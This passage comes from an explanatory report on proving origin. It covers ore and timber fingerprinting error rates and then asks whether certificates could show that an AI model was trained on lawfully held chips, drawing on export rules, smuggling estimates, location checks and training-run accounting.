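D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The laboratory takes the median D across the elements and rejects the claimed origin if that median exceeds a cut-off. Researchers set the cut-off by looking at how much samples from the same mine normally differ.

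*Analytical Proof of Origin for Raw Materials* (Melcher, Dietrich and Gäbler, 2021) reports trials of this method on coltan and tin ore. Four coltan samples from one mine correctly matched one another, but between 43 and 65 percent of the database samples from other places would also have passed as that mine's ore. In the tin trial, only 11 to 21 percent of samples from elsewhere would have passed, and again no genuine sample failed. The tin trial did better because the researchers had enough reference samples to set a cut-off specific to the mine being tested.

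A stricter cut-off in ore fingerprinting catches more smuggled ore but leads to more false accusations against honest miners. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, tried two cut-offs on seven samples from one tin mine. All seven passed the looser one, but two failed some of their comparisons under the stricter one, and one of those failed half. Melcher and his co-authors favour leniency because a wrong rejection would accuse an innocent person or company.

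### Rough and polished diamonds

Laboratories can often narrow down where a ruby or emerald came from, because these stones grow in the earth's crust and absorb plenty of trace elements from its varied rocks. A diamond is nearly pure carbon, and the trace elements in a gem-quality stone often amount to a few parts per trillion. Nitrogen, its most common impurity, can vary tenfold within a single stone, so no laboratory can tell where a random loose rough diamond was mined.

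Some mines produce recognisable stones. Many Marange diamonds have an opaque coating and radiation damage, and the Argyle mine in Australia, which closed in 2020, was a leading source of pink diamonds. Such features suggest a stone's origin but do not prove it.

Polishing removes a diamond's coating and natural shape, which leaves fewer clues to where it was mined. Sampling a polished stone with a laser would also leave a pit in it. A laboratory can sometimes match a polished diamond to a rough one it examined earlier, because some internal features survive cutting. The match confirms which stone it is, but the laboratory still needs a record to know which mine it came from.

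### What a positive result is worth

Suppose customs officers test 1,000 shipments, of which 50 have a false origin. The test catches 90 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

- false shipments flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- honest shipments flagged: 950 × 0.05 ≈ 48

Slightly more than half of the flagged shipments are honest, even though the test is right at least 90 percent of the time for both kinds, because honest shipments outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. A flag still raises the chance that a shipment is false from 5 percent to about 49 percent, which is a good reason to open an inquiry. An official could then ask for harvest records, compare quantities and take more samples.

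The result should not be enough on its own. Even if every false origin meant illegal wood, a 49 percent probability would fall just short of the Lacey Act's more-likely-than-not standard for forfeiture.

The same calculation with the published error rates gives these results:

| Test | False shipments flagged, out of 50 | Honest shipments flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
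| The example above | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Birch, claimed country | 20 | 48 | 30% |
| Birch, claimed block of forest | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Coltan, claimed mine | 18 to 29 | 0 | 100%, from very few samples |
| Tin ore, claimed mine | 40 to 45 | 0 | 100%, from very few samples |

Most flags from the birch test would be wrong at this base rate. The coltan test would miss roughly half the false shipments, so passing it would do little to reduce suspicion of a shipment.

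Officials can make a weak test more useful by choosing which shipments they test. If they pick suppliers whose exports have jumped, and half the selected shipments are false, about 95 percent of the flags in the first example are correct.

They can also test several shipments from the same supplier. If they tested ten from each birch supplier and investigated after three flags, then at the country-level rates they would investigate about 83 percent of suppliers who always lie about the origin and about 1 percent of those who never do. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all of a supplier's wood comes from one forest that happens to resemble the claimed country, the ten tests may repeat the same error.

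### Why laboratories test so few shipments

Reference collections have large gaps. Mortier and colleagues had only 24 Russian samples, all of birch, and they call for more from central and eastern Russia. They had none from Turkey or Kazakhstan, two countries through which dealers have routed Russian plywood, so their model could not check a claim that wood grew in either country. Collected wood also has to be analysed. Field teams gathered 7,903 samples from 3,867 trees for the project, but the laboratory analysed only 905 of them, and the researchers added the Russian samples from earlier work.

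A reference collection can also contain mislabelled samples. If a mine already has smuggled ore on its heap when the sampler arrives, the laboratory will later treat ore from the same source as the mine's own.

Tests cost money, and few people can do them reliably. When Wiedenhoeft and colleagues surveyed American wood experts in 2019, those who charged for identification asked $50 to $200 per specimen. The 13 who gave details identified about 830 specimens a year in total. Even if they tripled that, they could check only about 1,000 products a year, while the United States imported more than 93 million pieces of wooden furniture in 2017.

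Five laboratories agreed to identify 55 specimens, and their scores ranged from 6 to 76 percent, though one laboratory attempted only ten. The other four correctly identified an average of 81 percent of the domestic woods they attempted but only 52 percent of the foreign ones, which made up most of the wood in the shop products.

Processing can erase the evidence that tests depend on. Heat damages DNA, pulping mixes many trees, and smelting removes the chemical differences between grains of ore. BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* therefore recommends testing between the mine and the local exporter, before the exporter blends the ore into a uniform container load.

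Blending can defeat the test earlier than that. If a tenth of the grains in a bag are smuggled, F(c) changes by at most 0.1 at any concentration, so D can rise by at most 0.1. In the tin trial, D between samples from the same mine averaged about 0.23, and the looser cut-off was about 0.35. A trader who mixed one part smuggled ore with nine parts local ore would often pass.

### Rwanda and the ore fingerprint

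The ore has to be tested before export, so the method depends on the exporting country's cooperation. Rwanda cooperated for years. According to BGR's *Analytical Fingerprint (AFP) in Rwanda*, Rwandan officials collected more than 500 reference samples from the country's mines with German support, and a laboratory to prepare samples opened in Kigali in 2013. A laboratory to analyse them opened in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, in 2018.

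Rwanda has since repeatedly refused to apply the method, Global Witness reported in June 2026, citing one unnamed expert who was involved. The group says the tool cost millions of dollars to develop and has never been used for its purpose. Rwanda questioned its reliability, while Global Witness says experts broadly accept it as highly effective and precise. Rwanda's mining board did not reply to the group. Rwanda's government denies supporting M23 and rejects the allegations against it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda*.

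The published trials give Rwanda's objection some support. In 2010 BGR said its data could distinguish many African ore provinces, "even down to individual concessions". Yet in the later coltan trial, about half the samples from elsewhere would have passed as one mine's ore. Coltan from Rwanda and eastern Congo comes from the same geological belt, which makes the two harder to tell apart. No correctly labelled sample failed, but very few were tested, and BGR acknowledges that one mine can contain several chemically different ore bodies. An honest exporter could therefore fail the test after its miners moved to a new pit. Coltan is Rwanda's second-largest export earner after gold, so a false accusation could be expensive.

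But the known errors mostly favour exporters. The lenient cut-off lets smuggled ore through to avoid wrongly flagging legitimate ore, so a government that wants to protect honest miners has less to fear from the test than smugglers do. BGR never meant the fingerprint to decide a case alone, and describes it as an optional check on tagging, for use in audits alongside other evidence. According to Global Witness, Rwanda also opposed a regional inquiry into mineral smuggling, which doubts about a laboratory method would not explain.

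A blind trial could settle much of the dispute over reliability. Rwanda and the Congo could each supply samples from known mines. An outside body could remove the labels and blend some of the ore, and the laboratory could then report which declared origins it would reject. Both sides would learn how often the test wrongly rejects ore from an honest mine and how much smuggled ore it misses.

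## What a certificate of compute provenance would have to prove

A grain of coltan carries traces of the rock it formed in. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs, and no published test is known to show from the weights which chips were used to train it. Even a test that identified the type of chip would not show whether the chip was smuggled, because a smuggled chip does the same calculations as one sold lawfully. A certificate would therefore have to rest on records that people made before and during training.

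### The claim

The certificate would have to prove that specific chips, lawfully held by the developer, trained a specific model at a stated site with a stated amount of computation. To check this, an official would need the chips' serial numbers, the developer's purchase or rental contracts, any export licences, evidence of where the chips were, and a count of the operations they performed. The official would also need proof that the recorded run produced this particular model file, just as the seal on a container of diamonds links the stones to their certificate.

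The word "lawfully" would cause disputes even if every record were accurate, because the rules keep changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Two identical processors in one Chinese data centre may therefore differ only in whether the exporter had a licence.

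Compliance is harder to certify for rented chips because the US Bureau of Industry and Security has changed its interpretation of the rules. The Bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that a control dating from 2023 already applied where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese firm that trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia in 2025 could therefore have followed the advice of the time and still be in breach under the present interpretation.

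### The control on model weights of January 2025

The United States once came close to judging models by the chips used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) brought a model made abroad under American export law if it was produced by a "complete plant", or a major component of one, that was itself a controlled chip or computer. The wording follows the older rule for foreign chip factories, with the data centre replacing the factory.

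The control covered only closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. It still applied if a developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) or quantized it (rounded the weights to save memory). The rule also included a warning that cloud companies helping a foreign customer train such a model should ask whether the customer meant to export it.

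Unlike a provenance certificate, the rule did not require a developer to know who had owned the chips before, because it covered models trained on lawfully bought chips as well as smuggled ones. The developer did need to know the type of chip and the number of operations.

The Bureau never enforced the rule, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so nobody found out whether it would have worked. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and formally removed it through that document in November 2026.

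### Law and pending law at the end of 2026

The November 2026 rule follows chips forward to their users, whereas a certificate would trace a model back to its chips. A seller now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the equivalent as 758 of Nvidia's H100 processors or 334 of the newer B200s.

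Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also extends to a data centre whose customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one or provides models to it. Sellers must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre refuses to share them, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew. Unlike a company that cannot trace its metal under Section 1502, a chip seller who cannot find out who will use the chips has to stop or apply for a licence.

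The text does not cover chips in American data centres, which were never exported. WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for all of it, since the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. That bill passed the House, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, but has not become law.

The Chip Security Act moved closer to becoming law on 3 December 2026, when the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can reveal diversion. Chipmakers would also have to notify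 the government if they suspect that chips have reached forbidden users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

The Act leaves the choice of mechanism open. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. The experiment in Gujarat supports her objection, since its repeat readings were unannounced.

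The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

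None of these measures would require a certificate for a model, but tracking the chips would supply one piece of evidence that diamond officials never had, a list of individual items with a known origin.

### From the chip maker to the weights

| Link in the chain | Records that exist | Natural choke point | Where identity is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Serial numbers, orders, electronic identity in newer chips | Very few designers and factories | Rarely here |
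| Reseller | Invoices, export filings, buyers' statements about use | Makers of AI servers | Someone swaps labels or ships the machines on with new papers |
| Data centre | Customer contracts, location checks, electricity bills | Sites large enough for big runs | The operator rents the chips to someone whose owners are unknown |
| Training run | Job logs, saved versions of the unfinished model | The software that assigns chips to jobs | The logs describe different work from what the chips did |
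| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the file | None | Someone alters the model or trains another one on its outputs |

The first link is the easiest to control. Nvidia has most of its chips made and packaged by one company, TSMC in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Conflict minerals come from thousands of mines. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) has required factories that make or package advanced chips to follow extra due diligence procedures. A factory has to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless it can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule reduced the ways it can do so.

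Records become less detailed after chips leave the factory. When a seller ships chips to an American-owned company in one of five countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, it must send the Bureau a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, which include the parties, product, quantity and date but not serial numbers. An official could use these reports to check totals, but not to tell whether a particular server in Kuala Lumpur was the one reported.

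### How many chips go missing

Customs figures for servers show the same kind of mismatch that Yager found in diamonds. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. As with diamonds, the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

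Juniewicz also estimated that the total capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling she assumes went undetected, and it leaves out Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

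SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s, or 2.1 million if they were all H200s. Either would exceed the top of Juniewicz's range, but SemiAnalysis's figure is from November 2026 and may include another year's smuggling. The conversion also assumes that the gigawatts refer to the chips alone.

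Investigators have documented far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit, used trade records to trace 50 suspect shipments worth about $13.4 million. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts roughly six American smuggling prosecutions. In one, prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro diverted $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025. In another, announced in October 2026, the owner of a company called Earthmade Computer faces charges over servers worth more than $300 million. The defendants in both cases may be acquitted.

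There is good evidence that many chips are diverted, but the number is uncertain by a factor of five or more. Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

### Finding out where a chip is

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometres cannot exceed

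d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t.

A chip in Shanghai could not reply to a computer in Kuala Lumpur in much less than 37 milliseconds, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated this kind of timing check on H100s.

Network delays make the location estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or to identify a building.

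On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties. Nvidia has not given a starting date. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a small program on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and that on the two newest generations of chip it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The H100 and H200 belong to an older generation that lacks this feature.

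The 100,000 covered processors are the ones whose owners agreed to the software, so good readings from them are weak evidence about smuggled ones. A diverted chip would most likely stop reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes offline licensing, which penalizes this by making a chip lose some of its functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its reports have arrived. Offline licensing would have to be built into chips before they leave the factory, and it would let whoever issues the confirmations disable customers' machines, which buyers in other countries may not accept.

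### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer uses chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. This is a bit under half the B200's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 27.8 million chip-hours,

which is about 11,600 chips running for 100 days.

Now suppose an inspector suspects that somebody carried out this run in secret at a site with 100,000 such chips. In 100 days the site can supply 100,000 × 2,400 = 240 million chip-hours, and the run would use 11.6 percent of them. The inspector can reconcile chip-hours much as an auditor reconciles logs and planks. If N is the number of chips, T the number of hours, and R the chip-hours that the operator has registered and the inspector has verified, the unexplained remainder is

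U = N × T − R.

If U is less than 27.8 million, the run did not happen at that site on those chips. To show this, the operator has to account for at least 88.4 percent of capacity.

| What the inspector finds | Unexplained chip-hours | Room for the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of 100 days' capacity verified | 12 million | No |
| 85 percent of 100 days' capacity verified | 36 million | Yes |
| 95 percent of a full year's capacity verified | 44 million | Yes, if the developer spread the run over the year |
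| 95 percent of 100 days' capacity verified, but 12,000 more chips are missing from the register | 12 million, plus 29 million that the inspector does not know about | Yes |

Chips break down and stand idle, so an unexplained remainder does not prove a secret run. Electricity use can help distinguish idle chips from working ones. B200s are rated at up to 1,000 watts, so 11,600 of them working hard would draw up to 11.6 megawatts more than if they were switched off, a difference that should show on the bill. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

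The third row shows why inspectors should check accounts over short periods, as ISO recommends for mass-balance books. Five percent of slack is enough to hide a large run over a year, but not over 100 days. A developer that hides a run by slowing it down, though, gets its model months late.

The operator can also exaggerate how much work its declared jobs needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose the site's declared jobs needed 160 million chip-hours of useful work, and the operator says that recomputation added half as much again, which accounts for all 240 million. If recomputation added only a quarter, the jobs used 200 million chip-hours, and the other 40 million were available for undeclared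 work. A sawmill can misstate its yield in the same way, but an inspector can measure recomputation by running part of the job again.

The missing chips in the last row are the most serious problem, because even a careful check of the site's accounts won't reveal them. The low end of Juniewicz's range, 290,000 H100s, has the processing power of about 127,000 B200s. If the owners could connect these chips into large enough clusters, they could complete 11 unregistered runs of this size every 100 days.

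### Receipts for training

Three papers from 2025 propose ways to make the records more reliable. The proposals are meant for international agreements to limit AI development, not for trade in models, but they call for nearly the same evidence that a certificate would need.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job. A developer could then prove that it had not trained a model above some limit by showing that its receipts account for the full capacity of its data centres and that none came from such a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that each receipt record the chip-hours used. A developer whose chips were almost always running could then explain their use only by disclosing every receipt, including any it would rather withhold.

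These receipts are better evidence of how much computation took place than of which model it produced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the software on the chips cannot assume that a cluster's inputs are the training data and its outputs are the finished weights, because someone could disguise the real data or model as something harmless on its way in or out. A certificate has to link the computation to a particular model file, because that file is what the buyer needs to know about.

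As of the 2025 papers, adding up declared and verified computing use was still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility as medium, with less than a year of further work needed. That may be fair for a cooperative company with one large site, but it's harder to believe for a hostile company with several sites and a reason to cheat.

### Would the usual laundering routes work?

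A developer whose model was trained on smuggled chips could try to get it certified in any of the four ways that worked for timber and minerals.

A developer could hide training done on smuggled chips by registering it at a lawful site, much as loggers invent trees on a lawful plot to cover timber cut elsewhere. Data centres are easier to inspect than forests, since an official can count the machines and read the electricity meter, but rerunning part of the training would not expose this fraud. If the developer hands over its real data and saved versions of the model, the rerun will match, because the lawful chips produce the same results as the smuggled ones. Only records that the chips made during the original run could show where it took place.

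People have already put genuine labels on the wrong hardware. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors "dummy servers" and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial numbers. In a Texas case, smugglers allegedly took Nvidia's labels off chips worth $160 million. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to move than a sticker, so this is the route technology can do most to close, provided inspectors check the key rather than the sticker.

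Smugglers usually send chips through a third country. Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of arranging exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China, using forged documents that gave Japan as the destination. A developer may not need to move hardware, as it can rent chips in the third country through a company whose ownership is hard to trace. The November rule addresses this by adding together the capacity of data centres linked over a network. At the limit of 12 million units, a developer would need about 35 separate and apparently unconnected rentals to finish the example run in 100 days.

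The people who issue the papers can also have a conflict of interest. Nvidia requires buyers of its most advanced servers to certify how they use them and to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that the inspections often fall to local salespeople, who earn money by selling, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. The same conflict arises when factories choose and pay their own auditors. The Senate has passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The idea is sensible, since traders and smugglers were the ones who named the buyers of Rubaya's coltan.

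A government would probably certify its own country's developers, as Kimberley Participants certify their own exports. If it wanted its AI industry to succeed, it would have even less reason to check carefully than Cameroon had to check for diamonds from the Central African Republic.

### Where models differ from diamonds and planks

Chips suit chain-of-custody controls better than diamonds, timber or conflict minerals do. Few firms make them, each has a serial number, and a single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even an expensive check adds proportionally little to the price. No coltan miner could afford to track ore by the grain. Certification becomes difficult once the chips have finished computing.

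Anyone with a model's weights can easily copy them. Unlike a plank's certificate, which covers one plank, a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) matches every exact copy, so nobody can slip an uncertified model in among certified ones. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The 2025 rule therefore extended control to altered versions, which is very hard to enforce because somebody has to prove that one file descends from another.

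Copying weakens the penalties far more. When American officials seize stolen ebony, they take it off the market, but if they seized a hard drive holding an unlawfully trained model, every other copy would still work. The Kimberley Process can put pressure on outsiders because their stones still have to reach a cutter and a buyer. A developer that publishes its weights for free has no buyers to lose, but one that sells access to companies in Europe and the United States would lose money under a rule that cloud platforms and business customers there may use only certified models.

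Renting makes it harder to say who "held" the chips. A server can stay in the same rack in Johor for three years, with its paperwork in order, while a series of customers train models on it. A location check would not detect the changes of customer. The certificate would need to name the customer and its owners for each rental period, but the data centre collects that information and has little reason to question it.

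The most awkward difference is that one model can learn from another, a practice called *distillation*. Suppose a developer uses smuggled chips to train a large model with 10²⁶ operations. It then has that model write millions of answers and uses them to train a smaller model on lawful chips. Training the smaller model takes 10²⁵ operations, or 1,160 chips running for 100 days. The smaller model may lack some of the large one's abilities but will probably have many of them, and its certificate would be accurate. A rule could require developers to declare any model whose outputs they trained on, as soy traders must declare every plot that could have contributed to a silo. This would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can visit a farm, but generated text looks much like any other text and may have been on the internet for years.

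The file itself offers only weak checks. For the simplest kind of language model, a common rule of thumb says that

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. With a trillion weights, 10²⁶ operations would mean about 17 trillion tokens. An official can count the weights in the file, but has to take the developer's word for the tokens, so a developer that wants to stay below a limit can simply declare fewer.

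### Does the chips' history matter?

One objection to certifying compute is that a model trained on smuggled chips is exactly as dangerous as the same model trained on lawful ones. Certification would therefore not distinguish a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers from one that only recommends films. Customers might also take "certified" to mean "safe", much as jewellery buyers misread "conflict-free".

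One argument for the certificate is that it would help enforce the chip controls. Countries ban stolen ebony to make theft less profitable, not because the wood is harmful. Similarly, smuggled chips would be worth less if models built with them could not be sold in rich countries. The effect depends on where the customers are. A Chinese developer that mainly serves Chinese users would lose little, and the Chinese military would lose nothing.

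The certificate's figure for computation is more relevant to danger, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The Bureau justified its November rule partly by arguing that access to this much computing power could help people develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. A regulator with a reliable figure would know which models to test first. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, and distillation produces capable models with little computation, so a low figure is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

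The history of the chips matters most if governments ever agree to limit training. An inspector verifying such an agreement would care whether a chip is on the register, not whether it had the right export licence in 2025, because a secret training run needs chips that nobody is counting. This is a good reason to track chips even if nobody ever issues a certificate for a model.
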